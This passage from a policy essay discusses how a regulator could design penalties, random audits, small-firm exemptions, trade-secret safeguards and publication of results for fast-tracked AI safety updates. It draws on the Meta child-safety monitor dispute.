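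Very large penalties can deter honest companies from using the fast route, because regulators make mistakes. With a penalty of $11 million and a 5% chance of a wrongful finding, an honest company expects to lose $550,000 each time it uses the route, more than the $500,000 it saves on review. It might then send the distress classifier through ordinary review, and users would wait longer for it. The regulator should therefore keep the largest penalties for false or withheld data, which it can prove more easily than a bad motive. A company whose honest estimate turns out wrong should have to repay its relief and send the profitable part through review.

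Raising the chance of detection is better than raising the penalty. If the regulator fully audits a random quarter of the files and finds 80% of the hidden features in them, the overall chance of detection is 20%, and a $5.5 million penalty is enough. Random audits also let the regulator estimate how many companies are cheating, which it can't do from tips alone. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would raise the chance further, since the growth team knows who proposed the warmer tone.

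The regulator could also penalize a company by suspending its exemption. For a company that ships 20 protective updates a year and saves $500,000 on each, a year's suspension would cost $10 million. But users would then wait three months for each update because of something the company did. The regulator could instead charge the full review fee for every update, which would also total $10 million, but let the company keep releasing urgent protections immediately so that users don't have to wait for them.

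### Small firms and trade secrets

Companies often object that outside supervision slows down safety work. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a Meta compliance executive testified that a court-ordered monitor would only delay new child safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Meta wanted to avoid the monitor, but the concern is reasonable if the monitor has to approve each feature before launch. It is much weaker if an auditor examines the records afterwards. Three months after the testimony, Meta accepted an auditor in its settlement with the other states. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, though not a perfect one.

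The expense is a more serious problem for small firms. Suppose registration, outside storage and an independent re-analysis cost $150,000 per update. Ten updates a year would cost the invented company 1.25% of its revenue, but a start-up with $3 million in revenue would spend half of it. The start-up would also have too few users to pass a strict margin. For small firms, the regulator could instead inspect the update's parts, accept a promise to send any extras through ordinary review, and conduct occasional random audits.

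It should, however, define "small" by number of users rather than revenue. Character.AI had millions of users while earning about a tenth of the revenue that triggers the heavier duties in California's and New York's frontier-model laws.

Experiment results are also valuable trade secrets. A rival could use them to learn which features keep people subscribed and how much they will pay. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if it would endanger confidential information, and companies will use a right like that broadly if nobody checks their reasons. Keeping the data on a secure system, where the analyst can run calculations but copy out only totals and averages, protects it better. The secure system also protects users, since a record of who set off a distress classifier is highly sensitive even with the names removed. The regulator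 can also bar the analyst from working for competitors for a few years.

Audit results can be kept too confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the independent check on Meta. But he told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. After the test of an AI update ends, the regulator could publish the registered plan, the upper bound on the gain and any objections from the auditor. A rival would learn little from knowing that an update raised revenue by less than 1%, but parents and researchers could see which safety claims someone had checked.
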